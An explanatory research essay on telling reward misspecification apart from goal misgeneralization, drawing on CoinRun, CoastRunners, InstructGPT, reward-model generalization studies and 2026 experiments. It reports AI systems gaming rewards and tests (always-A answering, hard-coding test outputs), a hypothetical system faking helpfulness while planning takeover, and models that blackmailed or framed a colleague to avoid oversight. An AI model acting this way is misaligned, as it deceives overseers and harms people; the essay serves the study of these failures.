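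In the second scenario, the system also realized during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment, which corresponds to goal misgeneralization.

Shah pointed out that these answers can't both be right, because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the second is clearly inner misalignment, then the first is either inner misalignment or ambiguous. The quiz is weak evidence about what researchers think after reflection, since people quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. One of Shah's guesses was that respondents had classified each scenario by whether the description focused on the training process or on the system's reasoning.

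Scoring the behaviour ought to be more reliable than reacting to how someone tells the story. But in this case the score depends on how the investigator describes the objective:

| Specified objective | Score for useless code that a captive merges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as judged by a programmer | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| Probability that a programmer merges it | High | Specification failure |

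During training, both descriptions gave the same results because the programmers merged the pull requests that were useful, so the investigator can't tell from the reward records which description is correct. The first description also doesn't specify which programmer should judge. A captive programmer might call the code useful out of fear, so the investigator would have to specify someone who can answer freely.

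Ngo notes that a third label, tampering, could apply to an agent that manipulates its human supervisors during an episode, but he thinks this is similar enough to other misbehaviour that it doesn't usually need a separate category.

In the longer story in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an investigator could use a reward model, because the company trains one on the programmers' comparisons. If that model takes only the pull request as input, it should give useless print statements a low score whether or not anyone merges them. But it couldn't detect the theft, because a system that stole money and kept writing excellent code would earn the same reward as an honest system that wrote the same code.

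### Several reasonable ways to extend a reward

Ngo thinks it makes sense to apply the original reward in a new environment that is fairly similar to the old one, as when a system that learned to play Go against an AI then plays against a person. He thinks it also makes sense when the reward is general, for example because it rests on human evaluation. But he is most concerned about policies that remain competent after a large change, such as a move from simulation to the real world. There may then be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators, which makes it harder to distinguish specification failure from goal misgeneralization.

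A verdict can still be sound if every reasonable extension supports it. Suppose the CoinRun agent moves to a game that contains gems and gold rings but no coins. One extension gives 10 points for a gem, another gives 10 for a ring because it is round and golden like a coin, and a third gives 10 for either. The agent runs past the gems and rings to the wall, although it could easily have picked them up. It scores 0 under every extension, while an agent that collects both kinds of object scores at least 10. The investigator doesn't need to know which extension the designers would have chosen to conclude that the agent isn't pursuing any of these goals.

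If the agent collects every ring and ignores every gem, the result is less clear. The agent gets the highest possible score under the second extension and 0 under the first, and it does only part of what the third rewards. More data about the agent wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about what the reward means in this game, not how the agent behaves.

The investigator should list the extensions before looking at the agent's behaviour, because otherwise it is easy to invent one that gives the expected verdict. Every extension should reproduce the rewards the agent received in training, but this test is not strict enough on its own. A reward for touching the wall also passes, because the coin was always beside the wall. Each extension should also have independent support, such as a comment in the reward code, an instruction to raters or a design document written before the failure.

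### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

If a reward model supplied the reward in training, the test uses that model's score for the new behaviour, even if people would disagree with it. A reward model's accuracy matters when it substitutes for whatever supplied the training reward, such as the original raters or a reward model that the developer won't share.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models predict preferences in datasets they weren't trained on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares safer and less safe answers. The model identified the preferred answer 89.28 percent of the time on new pairs from the same dataset, but only 64.88 percent of the time on Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, where guessing would give 50 percent.

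Much of this drop occurred because the second dataset, Anthropic's, is harder to predict. Even a model trained on that dataset reached only 72.54 percent on it, so the loss from training on the other dataset was about 7.7 percentage points. The average loss across all pairs of datasets was 5.22 points. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling policies, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Some of the apparent error may therefore be a real difference in what the labellers preferred.

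Accuracy of 65 percent is too low to settle a case like InstructGPT's. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the raters would have been equally likely to prefer the tips or the refusal. If a reward model with this accuracy scores the refusal higher, the probability that the raters would have preferred it rises only to 65 percent. If five such models all scored the refusal higher and their errors were independent, the probability would rise to about 96 percent. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and if all five always made the same ones, the probability would still be 65 percent.

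A reward model's average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict preferences accurately overall while failing systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. Harmful requests could easily be such a subgroup, and benchmarks don't necessarily reveal the failure. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is deliberately conservative in areas of safety where users may disagree about what a model should do, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a reward model handles contested refusals.

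Unwanted behaviour is particularly hard for a reward model to score because the model may have been trained on few examples of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports that three of them gave rising rewards over the course of videos in which real robots were visibly failing at tasks. The models ranked pairs of attempts correctly 72 to 77 percent of the time on simple tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it, but their accuracy approached chance on more complex tasks. An investigator who used one of these models as a substitute for the training reward could mistake its overly generous scores for evidence of a specification failure.

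An investigator can check in advance whether a reward model's training comparisons cover the relevant cases. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data? (2026)* finds that a reward model generalizes well when its training comparisons cover the kind of cases it will judge and when it learns large differences between good and bad answers. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and on another dataset learned fairly large differences but had poor coverage of a third dataset, where they did worse than a model with better coverage.

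Retraining a lost or private reward model on the original data might not reproduce its scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two types of reward model that can share the same data, loss function and starting model. An explicit reward model adds a small component that converts the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one calculates the score from how much training has changed the answer's probability. The implicit models relied more on the particular words in an answer, and they often did worse than the explicit models on paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did about as well as the explicit models or better.

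An implicit reward model is especially unsuitable for testing the language model that defines it. Training that makes an answer more probable also raises the answer's implicit reward, so unwanted behavior the model has learned will tend to score well.

### What each substitute can establish

| Substitute | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The original raters, with their training instructions | How the rating procedure would score the behaviour | Their views may have changed, and small samples leave wide intervals |
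| New raters, with the same instructions | Roughly the same, if they judge like the original raters | They may differ on contested prompts |
| Several other reward models | Whether the result depends on one model's quirks | They may share blind spots |
| The written rating instructions | Which considerations raters were supposed to weigh, and in what order | They leave hard cases to judgement |

When human judgement was the specified objective, the best option is usually to ask the original raters again. They should not know which answer the investigator suspects, and should follow the same instructions they used to produce the training data. InstructGPT's labellers later worked under the opposite priorities, which might have affected how they applied the original ones.

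New raters are a reasonable alternative for ordinary prompts. OpenAI trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of its labellers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the preferences of these new labellers with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers they were trained on. But this small average difference doesn't show that two groups would agree about the tips on stealing. An investigator should recruit people with backgrounds similar to the original raters' and screen them the same way.

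Several reward models cost less to use than human raters and can score thousands of answers. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests preventing failures by training several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when they disagree. An investigator can likewise treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that the case needs human raters. Agreement is weaker evidence because, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), combining reward models makes them more robust in new settings but does not remove all their blind spots. Raters' preferences also vary. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on a range of preferences, and the best chose correctly in only 69.97 percent of pairs.

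Written instructions can rule out some interpretations of the objective. If raters were told to put helpfulness first, the investigator can't assume that a harmful answer would have scored low. But instructions seldom decide a close case. In its published instructions, OpenAI told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly more harmful and the subject was not high-stakes. For borderline cases, it told them to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

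Turning instructions into a detailed checklist doesn't remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained on scores from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions outside the training set, the rubric score and a more trusted "gold" score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising to 72 percent. If such a rubric were only a stand-in for human judgement, an investigator who relied on it could overestimate how highly people would rate the model's later answers.

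### When to report "undetermined"

An investigator should report "undetermined" if the remaining uncertainty could reverse the verdict. This can happen when a score exists in principle but the investigator can't measure it well enough, as in the poll of 20 raters, where recruiting more raters might resolve the uncertainty. An outsider who has only substitute reward models should also report "undetermined", unless those models have proved accurate on similar inputs or other evidence supports them.

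The training reward can also be impossible to evaluate because the objective has no settled meaning in the new setting. If usefulness and merges always coincided in training and the company never specified which it meant, asking more programmers would not settle which one the pull-request system was trained for. The company can choose a definition for its next system, but applying it to the old one would be a new decision, not a discovery about how that system was trained. The investigator should therefore give the verdict under each reading.

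The report should also state any parts of the diagnosis that are not in doubt. InstructGPT clearly gave competent advice on stealing, and OpenAI's written standards counted such advice as harmful. But nobody outside OpenAI could establish how the training reward would have ranked that advice against a refusal, so *Goal Misgeneralization* lists InstructGPT only as a "possible example". An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could look up how labellers ranked answers to similar requests, run the original reward model on the advice and the refusal, and poll raters under the training instructions. If the three results disagreed, the investigator should report each one separately rather than average them.

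## What a verdict says about cause and remedy

If OpenAI polled its raters and found that they would clearly have preferred a refusal to InstructGPT's tips on stealing, the verdict would be goal misgeneralization. But if nobody rated an answer of this kind during training, the raters' preference had no effect on the model, which raises the question of how it could explain what the model did.

### A reward the agent never received

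A reader raised this objection with Rohin Shah after he described his quiz about pull requests. The reader thought investigators could often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the labellers, but considered it silly to classify a system's failures by a reward that had no influence on the final system. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to doubt the approach.

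An example from CoinRun illustrates the objection. Suppose two teams both want an agent that collects coins. They train the same network on the same levels, with the same random seed and the coin always beside the end wall. Team A's code rewards touching the coin, and Team B's rewards reaching the spot beside the wall. The rewards are the same throughout both training runs, so if nothing else varies, the two agents end up with identical weights. In a new level with the coin elsewhere, both run past it to the wall. By the test, Team A's agent shows goal misgeneralization and Team B's shows a specification failure, even though the agents are identical.

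A defender of the test can reply that it shows where objectives disagree and doesn't have to explain how the disagreement arose. The two teams' agents are the same, but Team A wrote down what it wanted and its agent pursues something else, while Team B's agent pursues what the team wrote down, which wasn't what it wanted.

The difference also matters when the teams resume training. Suppose both add levels with the coin in random places without changing their code. Team A's agent will lose reward when it runs past a coin, while Team B's will lose reward if a detour for a coin keeps it from reaching the wall. So the score in the new setting shows whether the current reward would correct the behaviour or reinforce it, but not where the behaviour came from.

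Sometimes the score is also indirect evidence about the cause. If the original CoastRunners boat found a similar lagoon on a new track, it would score highly by circling there. It learned to circle because the same scoring rule rewarded circling in the old lagoon, not because of the points in the new one. An investigator can infer the cause from the score only after checking that the agent earned reward for similar behavior in training.

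### Three ways to sort failures

Shah considers three ways of sorting failures into outer and inner misalignment and doesn't much like any of them. The objective-based approach, which underlies counterfactual reward evaluation, sorts failures by the gaps between the intended objective, the specified objective and the pursued goal. Shah objects mainly that someone has to decide what the reward would have been in situations that never came up in training, as with the pull requests.

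Sorting by generalization avoids this by considering only the feedback the system received. If that feedback was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in a new situation, the failure is inner misalignment. This still requires some guesswork about actions the system didn't take in training. For example, an investigator might need to know what reward a pull request would have earned if it had left out a requested feature to avoid a security vulnerability.

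The result also depends on what counts as good feedback. Shah gives two possible definitions:

- Good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones.
- Good feedback rewards good outputs only if the system chose them for the right reasons, and doesn't reward bad ones.

In both of his pull-request scenarios, the programmers approved only useful code during training, so both are inner misalignment under the first definition. Under the second definition, the scenario in which the system wrote useful code to trick people is outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded a deception. The other scenario is ambiguous because it doesn't state the system's reasons.

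Real feedback is usually a mixture of good and bad. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, so some of their ratings must have been wrong by any single standard. Shah asks how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer misalignment, and there is no obvious answer.

Sorting by root cause is meant for failures to which incorrect rewards and inductive biases both contribute. The investigator asks which was the main cause. Shah considers this an improvement for intuitive purposes but finds it hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause.

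*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) responds to the last problem by looking for every part of the training setup that could have been better. In CoinRun, the levels lacked variety, the learning algorithm may have settled on one strategy too early, and the reward could have been larger for agents that reached the coin quickly. But such a list is useful only if someone can tell which improvements would have changed the outcome. With the coin always beside the wall, for example, an agent heading for the wall would have received the same speed bonus as one heading for the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents already had a mild incentive to hurry, since they trained with a discount factor of 0.999.

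Shah advises against sorting arbitrary failures. He accepts that CoastRunners is clearly specification gaming and CoinRun is clearly goal misgeneralization, but he thinks many other cases fit neither category. He would rather use the ideas to plan how to build a safe system. Developers would decide what good feedback means, create a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would act badly, so they can fix the problem.

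This is good advice for a story like the one about pull requests, where nobody has settled what the reward is. It's less persuasive when designers have the reward code and a real failure to examine, because the score helps them decide whether to change the code, the training levels or both.

### How far the training rewards would have had to change

*Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a causal alternative. Ngo points out that if a policy isn't trained further in the new environment, its misbehaviour there must come from the rewards it received during training and the inductive biases that shaped how it generalized. The cause can't depend on how anyone evaluates the reward in the new environment.

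Training rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action, so Ngo suggests asking how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected data points had a large effect, the failure is clearly outer misalignment. If the inductive biases were so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped, it is inner misalignment. He expects rewards to be the more common cause when the new environment resembles the training one, and inductive biases when it is very different.

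CoinRun is fairly easy to classify this way. Let π_coin be a policy that goes to the coin and π_wall one that goes to the wall, and suppose they take the same actions whenever the coin is beside the wall. Then for every training level θ and every reward R that depends only on what happens in the level,

V^R(π_coin; θ) = V^R(π_wall; θ).

No change to the rewards could have made one policy earn more than the other in training. A different reward might still have affected which policy the network learned, for example by changing what it learned first. But to make the reward favour coins over walls, the designers would also have had to change the levels.

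Most cases are harder to diagnose. Ngo suggests that researchers might measure the effect of the rewards with techniques that trace a system's outputs back to particular training data. A more direct method is to change the rewards and train again. Each of Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so they could have done this several times. Fully retraining a large language model to settle a diagnosis would rarely be practical.

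The line between inner and outer misalignment could also move as training methods improve. Rewards usually depend on a policy's behaviour, but Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that also depend on a network's internal activations. If these worked, designers could blame more failures on not having penalized the right activations, and those failures would count as outer misalignment. Ngo welcomes this because he thinks turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

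### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the distinction for a limited class of systems. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the reinforcement learning literature is behaviorist, including those for winning at chess or balancing a pole.

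Byrnes is mainly concerned with possible future systems that plan using a learned model of the world. When such a system trains on a behaviorist reward, he thinks its failures divide naturally into two types. Either the system did the wrong thing and got rewarded anyway, or it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. If the first type is rare, the reward represents the designers' intentions about as well as a behaviorist reward can, and he expects replacing it with another would only make things worse.

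The CoinRun agent wasn't a planner of this type, but the same reasoning applies. In training, it reached the coin as intended, but for the wrong reason, since it was only moving right. Its designers had nothing to gain from adjusting the reward for coins. But this reasoning depends on what happened in training, not on the score in a new setting, so it supports sorting failures by generalization more than it supports the test.

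Byrnes concedes that the division sometimes fails when the reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Suppose the designers of the CoinRun agent could have used a tool to read its network, detect whether it was tracking the coin, and withhold the reward if it wasn't. Then rewarding an agent that ignored the coin looks like a mistake in the reward. Byrnes hopes rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts will help, because he believes behaviorist rewards would make advanced AI systems egregiously misaligned.

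He also warns against expecting separate solutions for outer and inner misalignment. His example is an agent that learns to predict its reward perfectly. It would realize that hacking the mechanism that produces the reward would earn it the most, and would do so. Training the agent to dislike this plan would make its predictions less accurate, which is worse inner alignment by his definition, even though the designers would welcome the change. Bringing the agent's goal closer to the specified objective is therefore an improvement only where that objective is right.

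### When training feedback and the new score disagree

*Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes the two failures in two ways. It attributes specification gaming to incorrect feedback and goal misgeneralization to underspecified feedback, meaning that several goals fit the feedback from training. Like the test, it also defines both failures by gaps between objectives. These definitions usually agree, but they can disagree when the feedback is correct throughout training and the rule that produced it is faulty elsewhere.

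The table below compares them, using Shah's first definition of good feedback. The score is for the unwanted behaviour in the new setting.

| Feedback in training | High score in the new setting | Low score in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | A boat that earned points for circling finds another lagoon with reappearing targets | The same boat circles in a lagoon with no targets |
| Good | A boat that trained on tracks where targets never reappear starts circling on a track where they do | An agent that trained with the coin beside the wall runs past a coin elsewhere |

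The test classifies both cases in the high-score column as specification failures and both in the low-score column as goal misgeneralization. Sorting the cases by generalization would group them by row instead.

The two methods agree about the boat that finds another lagoon with targets. It earned points for circling in training and would earn them again on the new track. The remedy is to correct the reward and retrain. Byrnes mentions adding waypoints along the course to the CoastRunners reward, or removing the targets from the game. Adding more lagoons to training without changing the score would only reinforce the circling.

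They also agree about the agent that runs past the coin. Its reward was right in training and is still right in the new levels, so the designers can keep the reward and add training levels with the coin in other places.

The boat in the empty lagoon is a harder case. The test's verdict is goal misgeneralization, but the boat learned to circle because circling earned points. If the designers relied on the verdict alone, they might keep the score as the reward and add training tracks with empty lagoons. The boat would then learn to pass the empty lagoons and look for ones with targets, which would serve the specified objective better but still not be racing. The designers should correct the reward first, then retrain the boat and test it again, because even a boat that races on the training tracks may have learned another proxy goal. Reward hacking that spreads to settings where it earns nothing,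 a concern with language models, would also belong in this cell.

The test and a causal explanation differ most for the boat that trained without reappearing targets. Under the test, this is a specification failure, because the score rewards circling on the new track. But the boat never received a wrong reward in training, so classifying failures by generalization makes this one inner misalignment.

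Neither "specification failure" nor "misgeneralization" quite fits the boat's circling. The scoring error had no influence on the boat, so it can't have caused the circling. But "misgeneralization" is a strange word for doing exactly what the score rewards on a track the boat has never seen, since the boat generalized badly only relative to what its designers wanted.

An obvious correction is to give points for each target only once. Call the old reward R and the corrected one R*. On the training tracks, no target ever comes back, so for every trajectory τ that the boat could take there,

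R(τ) = R*(τ).

If the designers retrain with R* on the same tracks and with the same random seed, they will get the same boat. Shah makes the general point that correcting feedback doesn't change the resulting system if the feedback was wrong only on inputs outside training. Adding tracks with reappearing targets while keeping R would be worse, because the boat could then earn points for circling during training. The designers need to make both changes, so that they train with R* on tracks where it gives different rewards from R.

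Some corrections would also change the rewards on the old tracks. For example, the designers could reward the boat for progress along the course instead of using the game's score. The boat would then earn reward between targets, and it might learn to race rather than to hit targets. The designers would have to try this to find out. If it worked, the answer to Ngo's question would suggest outer misalignment after all, because a modest change to the training rewards would have prevented the circling.

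InstructGPT may be a real example of a model whose training feedback was good but whose harmful answer would still have scored high. Suppose its training included no requests for help with crimes, but raters would have preferred its tips on stealing to a refusal. Rewriting the raters' instructions would then do little to fix this failure until raters saw harmful requests. But if raters had rewarded similar answers in training, the feedback would be bad, and OpenAI would need to correct or remove those ratings.

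A score in the new setting doesn't show whether the system earned reward for something like the unwanted behaviour during training. The designers should therefore search the training data for such cases before choosing a remedy. If they find any, they should correct those rewards. If they don't, they should check that the reward is correct in the new situations and then add those situations to training.

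### Broadening the training data

Langosco and colleagues tested this remedy by training CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in test levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and larger shares helped more. The researchers separately measured how often the agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training. This matters because an agent that dies early never reaches the end, so it could seem to have a better goal when it had only become worse at the game.

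It's striking that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels was enough to make such a difference, because an agent that ignores coins loses very little reward in those levels. Suppose it happened to pick up every coin beside the wall and 40 percent of the randomly placed ones. It would miss the coin in 60 percent of that 2 percent, or 1.2 percent of all levels, and its average reward would fall from 10 to 9.88.

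Other tasks may need a larger share of such levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Cheese in the Corner did with standard training. The added levels also have to vary widely, since Langosco and colleagues' maze agents still relied on the corner after training on levels that moved the cheese only slightly.

*Goal Misgeneralization* reports that more diverse training also prevented the failure when Shah's team tried it on CoinRun. The paper says the creators of the agent that followed the anti-expert suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to be selective about whom it followed.

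These remedies are easy to propose once someone has observed the failure, but it is hard to know beforehand what to vary. The paper imagines an AI system that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the system learned to book restaurants rather than wherever she preferred to meet. During the pandemic, it keeps booking them even though it knows she would rather have a video call, and it tells her that she can't catch the disease if she is vaccinated. To prevent this through training data, its designers would have had to include situations in which people avoid restaurants. The paper points out that many other conditions also stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major world war.

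*Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) proposes deliberately training on some of the most important situations, such as decisions about whether to evade human control or how to run the world if the opportunity arose. The post suggests this might help if it is consistent with the training that develops the system's capabilities, but could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Developers would have to invent most of these situations and decide how to reward behaviour that nobody has observed, and a mistake in those rewards would turn good feedback into bad feedback.

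Where developers can't anticipate the right situations, *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests two research directions. One is to study inductive biases well enough to make them favour the intended goal. The other is to use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to select models that behave well for good reasons. The paper says that no combination of the techniques available in 2022 was a complete solution. A deceptive model might learn to deceive the interpretability tools.

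Retraining may also change what a system does without changing its goal. Ngo suggests that some advanced systems that keep learning after deployment might quickly change their goals in response to feedback. Others might need penalties for many examples of misbehaviour, because a penalty could teach them only that people are likely to catch that kind. Developers usually train an agent, watch it, and adjust the reward or environment. Byrnes expects this cycle to fail once an AI system can anticipate the adjustments and hide its intentions.

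Good behaviour in the situations used for retraining is therefore weak evidence that the remedy worked. The designers should keep some distinguishing situations out of the retraining and repeat the test on them. For CoinRun, those could be levels with the end wall on the left.

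## Applying the test to language models

For language models, shuffling the answer options in multiple-choice questions is a close equivalent of moving CoinRun's coin away from the wall. The model's accuracy will stay about the same if it learned to solve the questions, but fall if it learned where the right answer usually appears.

### Always answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar ran this experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a question with four options and had GPT-4.1-mini write the wrong ones, based on common mistakes. They then trained small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on two versions of the same 1,266 questions. The right answer varied among A, B, C and D in one version and was always A in the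 other. In both versions, they rewarded the model for choosing the right option and formatting its response correctly, but not for good reasoning.

Every answer that earned the correctness reward in the always-A version was correct. But choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem, so none of the training questions was a distinguishing situation. The researchers tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers, where A is wrong about three quarters of the time.

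After training on shuffled answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67 percent of these questions right and chose A for 33 percent. After training on the always-A version, it got about 26 percent right and chose A for 99 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, always-A training cut accuracy from 82 to 31 percent and raised the share of A answers from 26 to 94 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy under the same reward.

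This is about as easy as counterfactual reward evaluation gets, because the reward compares the chosen letter with an answer key and works the same way on shuffled questions. Random guessing would get 25 percent right. If we take the Qwen model trained on shuffled answers as the reference, the model trained on always-A has a normalized score of

(0.26 − 0.25) / (0.67 − 0.25) ≈ 0.02.

The reward for layout drops out of this calculation if all the policies earn it equally.

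The 99 percent rate doesn't show that the model was still competent, because choosing A is trivial. The reasoning that the models wrote out before answering is better evidence. In one response, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, and they used two methods to measure how often it happened. The first was a numeric check for responses that chose the wrong option even though the last number in the reasoning was right. The second used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test responses that each method counted as decoupled.

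| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

The two methods give very different results for the 3B model, and the judge finds quite a few decoupled responses even in small models trained on shuffled answers. The numeric check is safer. By that measure, the 1.5B model still solved at least 29 percent of the problems and then discarded the answer, which is strong evidence of goal misgeneralization. Llama 3.2 1B is harder to diagnose. Its rate is low under both kinds of training, perhaps because its reasoning seldom reached the right answer, so its low score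 might reflect a capability failure.

The researchers also tested whether the models chose answers by position or by content. They asked each model to choose a career, with "Earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The 1.5B model trained on always-A chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples, but never chose it when the options were swapped. The reward had no answer key for this question, but any reasonable key would mark honest work as correct, so the verdict doesn't depend on which reasonable key is used. The test used only one prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

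After 200 more training steps on shuffled questions, the 3B model's decoupling rate on the numeric check fell back to zero, which suggests it could already do the intended task before retraining. The 1.5B model improved less. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, two of its three training runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time, and it still chose killing in 70 percent of samples. Repeating the test only on mathematics could have hidden how much of the position habit remained.

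### Two rewards for the same task

Mishra and colleagues knew that the fault lay in their levels, not their reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) set up the opposite case by deliberately using a flawed reward. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward, which matches the instructions in the prompt, and a flawed reward, which favours something else. They trained one copy of a model on each reward and tested both copies on the same new prompts. They count a response as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring) if it earns more under the flawed reward than under the true one.

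| Task | True reward | Flawed reward | Hacking after training on the true reward | Hacking after training on the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | 1 for staying within the limit | 1 for exceeding it | 0% | 100% |
| Judge two responses | Higher the closer the scores are to a tie | Higher the closer the scores are to 0.9 for the response by Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
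| Write code | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

The ranges cover three open models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia.

Because the researchers wrote both rewards, we know that the copies trained on the flawed one behave as it encourages, so their failures are specification failures. But an outsider who saw only the prompt, which sets a limit of 909 words, and a fluent response three times as long might assume that training had enforced the limit and diagnose goal misgeneralization.

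In the judging task, the model has to divide one point between a response by Gemini and a response by Claude, using only pairs that people had liked equally. If it gives Gemini p, the true reward is 1 − |p − 0.5| and the flawed reward is 1 − |p − 0.9|. That gives these scores:

| Behaviour | True reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Declares a tie | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gives Gemini 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
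| Picks p at random between 0 and 1, on average | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A judge that always favours Gemini scores 0.60 out of 1 under the true reward, which is worse than the 0.75 for random judging. With a tie, which scores 1.00, as the reference, the judge's normalized score is (0.60 − 0.75) / (1.00 − 0.75) = −0.6. Under the flawed reward, a tie scores only 0.01 more than random judging, so the biased judge would get a meaningless normalized score of 41. The raw scores are enough to show that the flawed reward favours the unwanted behaviour, which scores 1.00, over the intended behaviour, which scores 0.60.

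Even a model that earns full marks under the true reward may not have learned to judge fairly. People liked the responses in every pair equally, so the model can earn full marks by declaring a tie without reading either response. Yan and Hewitt later had another language model guess each reward from samples of the trained models' outputs, and for the true reward it proposed that the scores should be equal regardless of quality. To find out whether the model had learned to judge fairly or only to declare ties, an investigator would need to test it on pairs in which people clearly preferred one response. The investigator would also have to decide whether the reward favors a tie or agreement with people in those cases.

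Single responses are least informative in the coding task. A program that fails every test earns 0 under both rewards, so it doesn't count as hacking, although a model aiming for a partly broken program could easily break it completely. Models trained on the true reward also wrote programs that passed some tests and failed others 11 to 15 percent of the time, presumably because of ordinary bugs. An investigator with one such program and no comparison model couldn't tell whether it was a hack or an ordinary bug. Yan and Hewitt allow for these bugs by subtracting the rate in the correctly trained copy. For the smaller OpenAI model, the rate is 67 percent with the flawed reward and 15 percent with the true one, so about (67 − 15) / 67, or 78 percent, of the apparent hacking is attributable to the flawed reward.

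### Cheating in training, misbehaviour elsewhere

In both of these studies, one verdict applies to nearly everything the model did, but other cases need two. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated a 2025 experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems and deliberately made the tests wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions included hints about both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

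The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading. An automated auditor also tried to draw out deception and other bad behaviour in longer conversations. Jose and Stastny averaged the results into a misalignment score. The score rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five runs that ended up cheating scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

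The cheating itself is a specification failure, because it scores higher than the intended behaviour. A program written to game the tests gets full marks, while a correct program fails because the tests are wrong. This case is even clearer than the boat race, where a boat that finished the course still earned some points.

The blackmail is harder to classify because no test suite applies to it. Read literally, the coding reward is 0 whether or not the model blackmails someone, and two low scores are inconclusive. One could instead use whatever scored the model's answers when Meta first trained it as an assistant. That would presumably rank blackmail below leaving people alone, which would make this goal misgeneralization with respect to the earlier objective, but only Meta could check. Outsiders can say only that no obvious reading of the coding reward favours blackmail, so the second stage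 isn't a specification failure in the way the first is.

The flawed reward still appears to have caused the blackmail, even though the blackmail may not score highly. When Jose and Stastny fixed the loopholes in the coding environment and trained on the same task, the models didn't become more misaligned. A developer who treated the blackmail as a separate fault and added training examples about it, but left the broken tests in place, would make the same mistake as the designers who add empty lagoons to the boat's training and keep the score.

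The reward doesn't fully explain how the models behave in other situations, because the instructions they get during training also matter. In other runs, Jose and Stastny kept the faulty tests but told the model during training that its only goal was to pass them and that reward hacking was acceptable here, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The cheating would get the same high score in both sets of runs, but its effects elsewhere were quite different, so the score doesn't predict how a model will behave in other situations.

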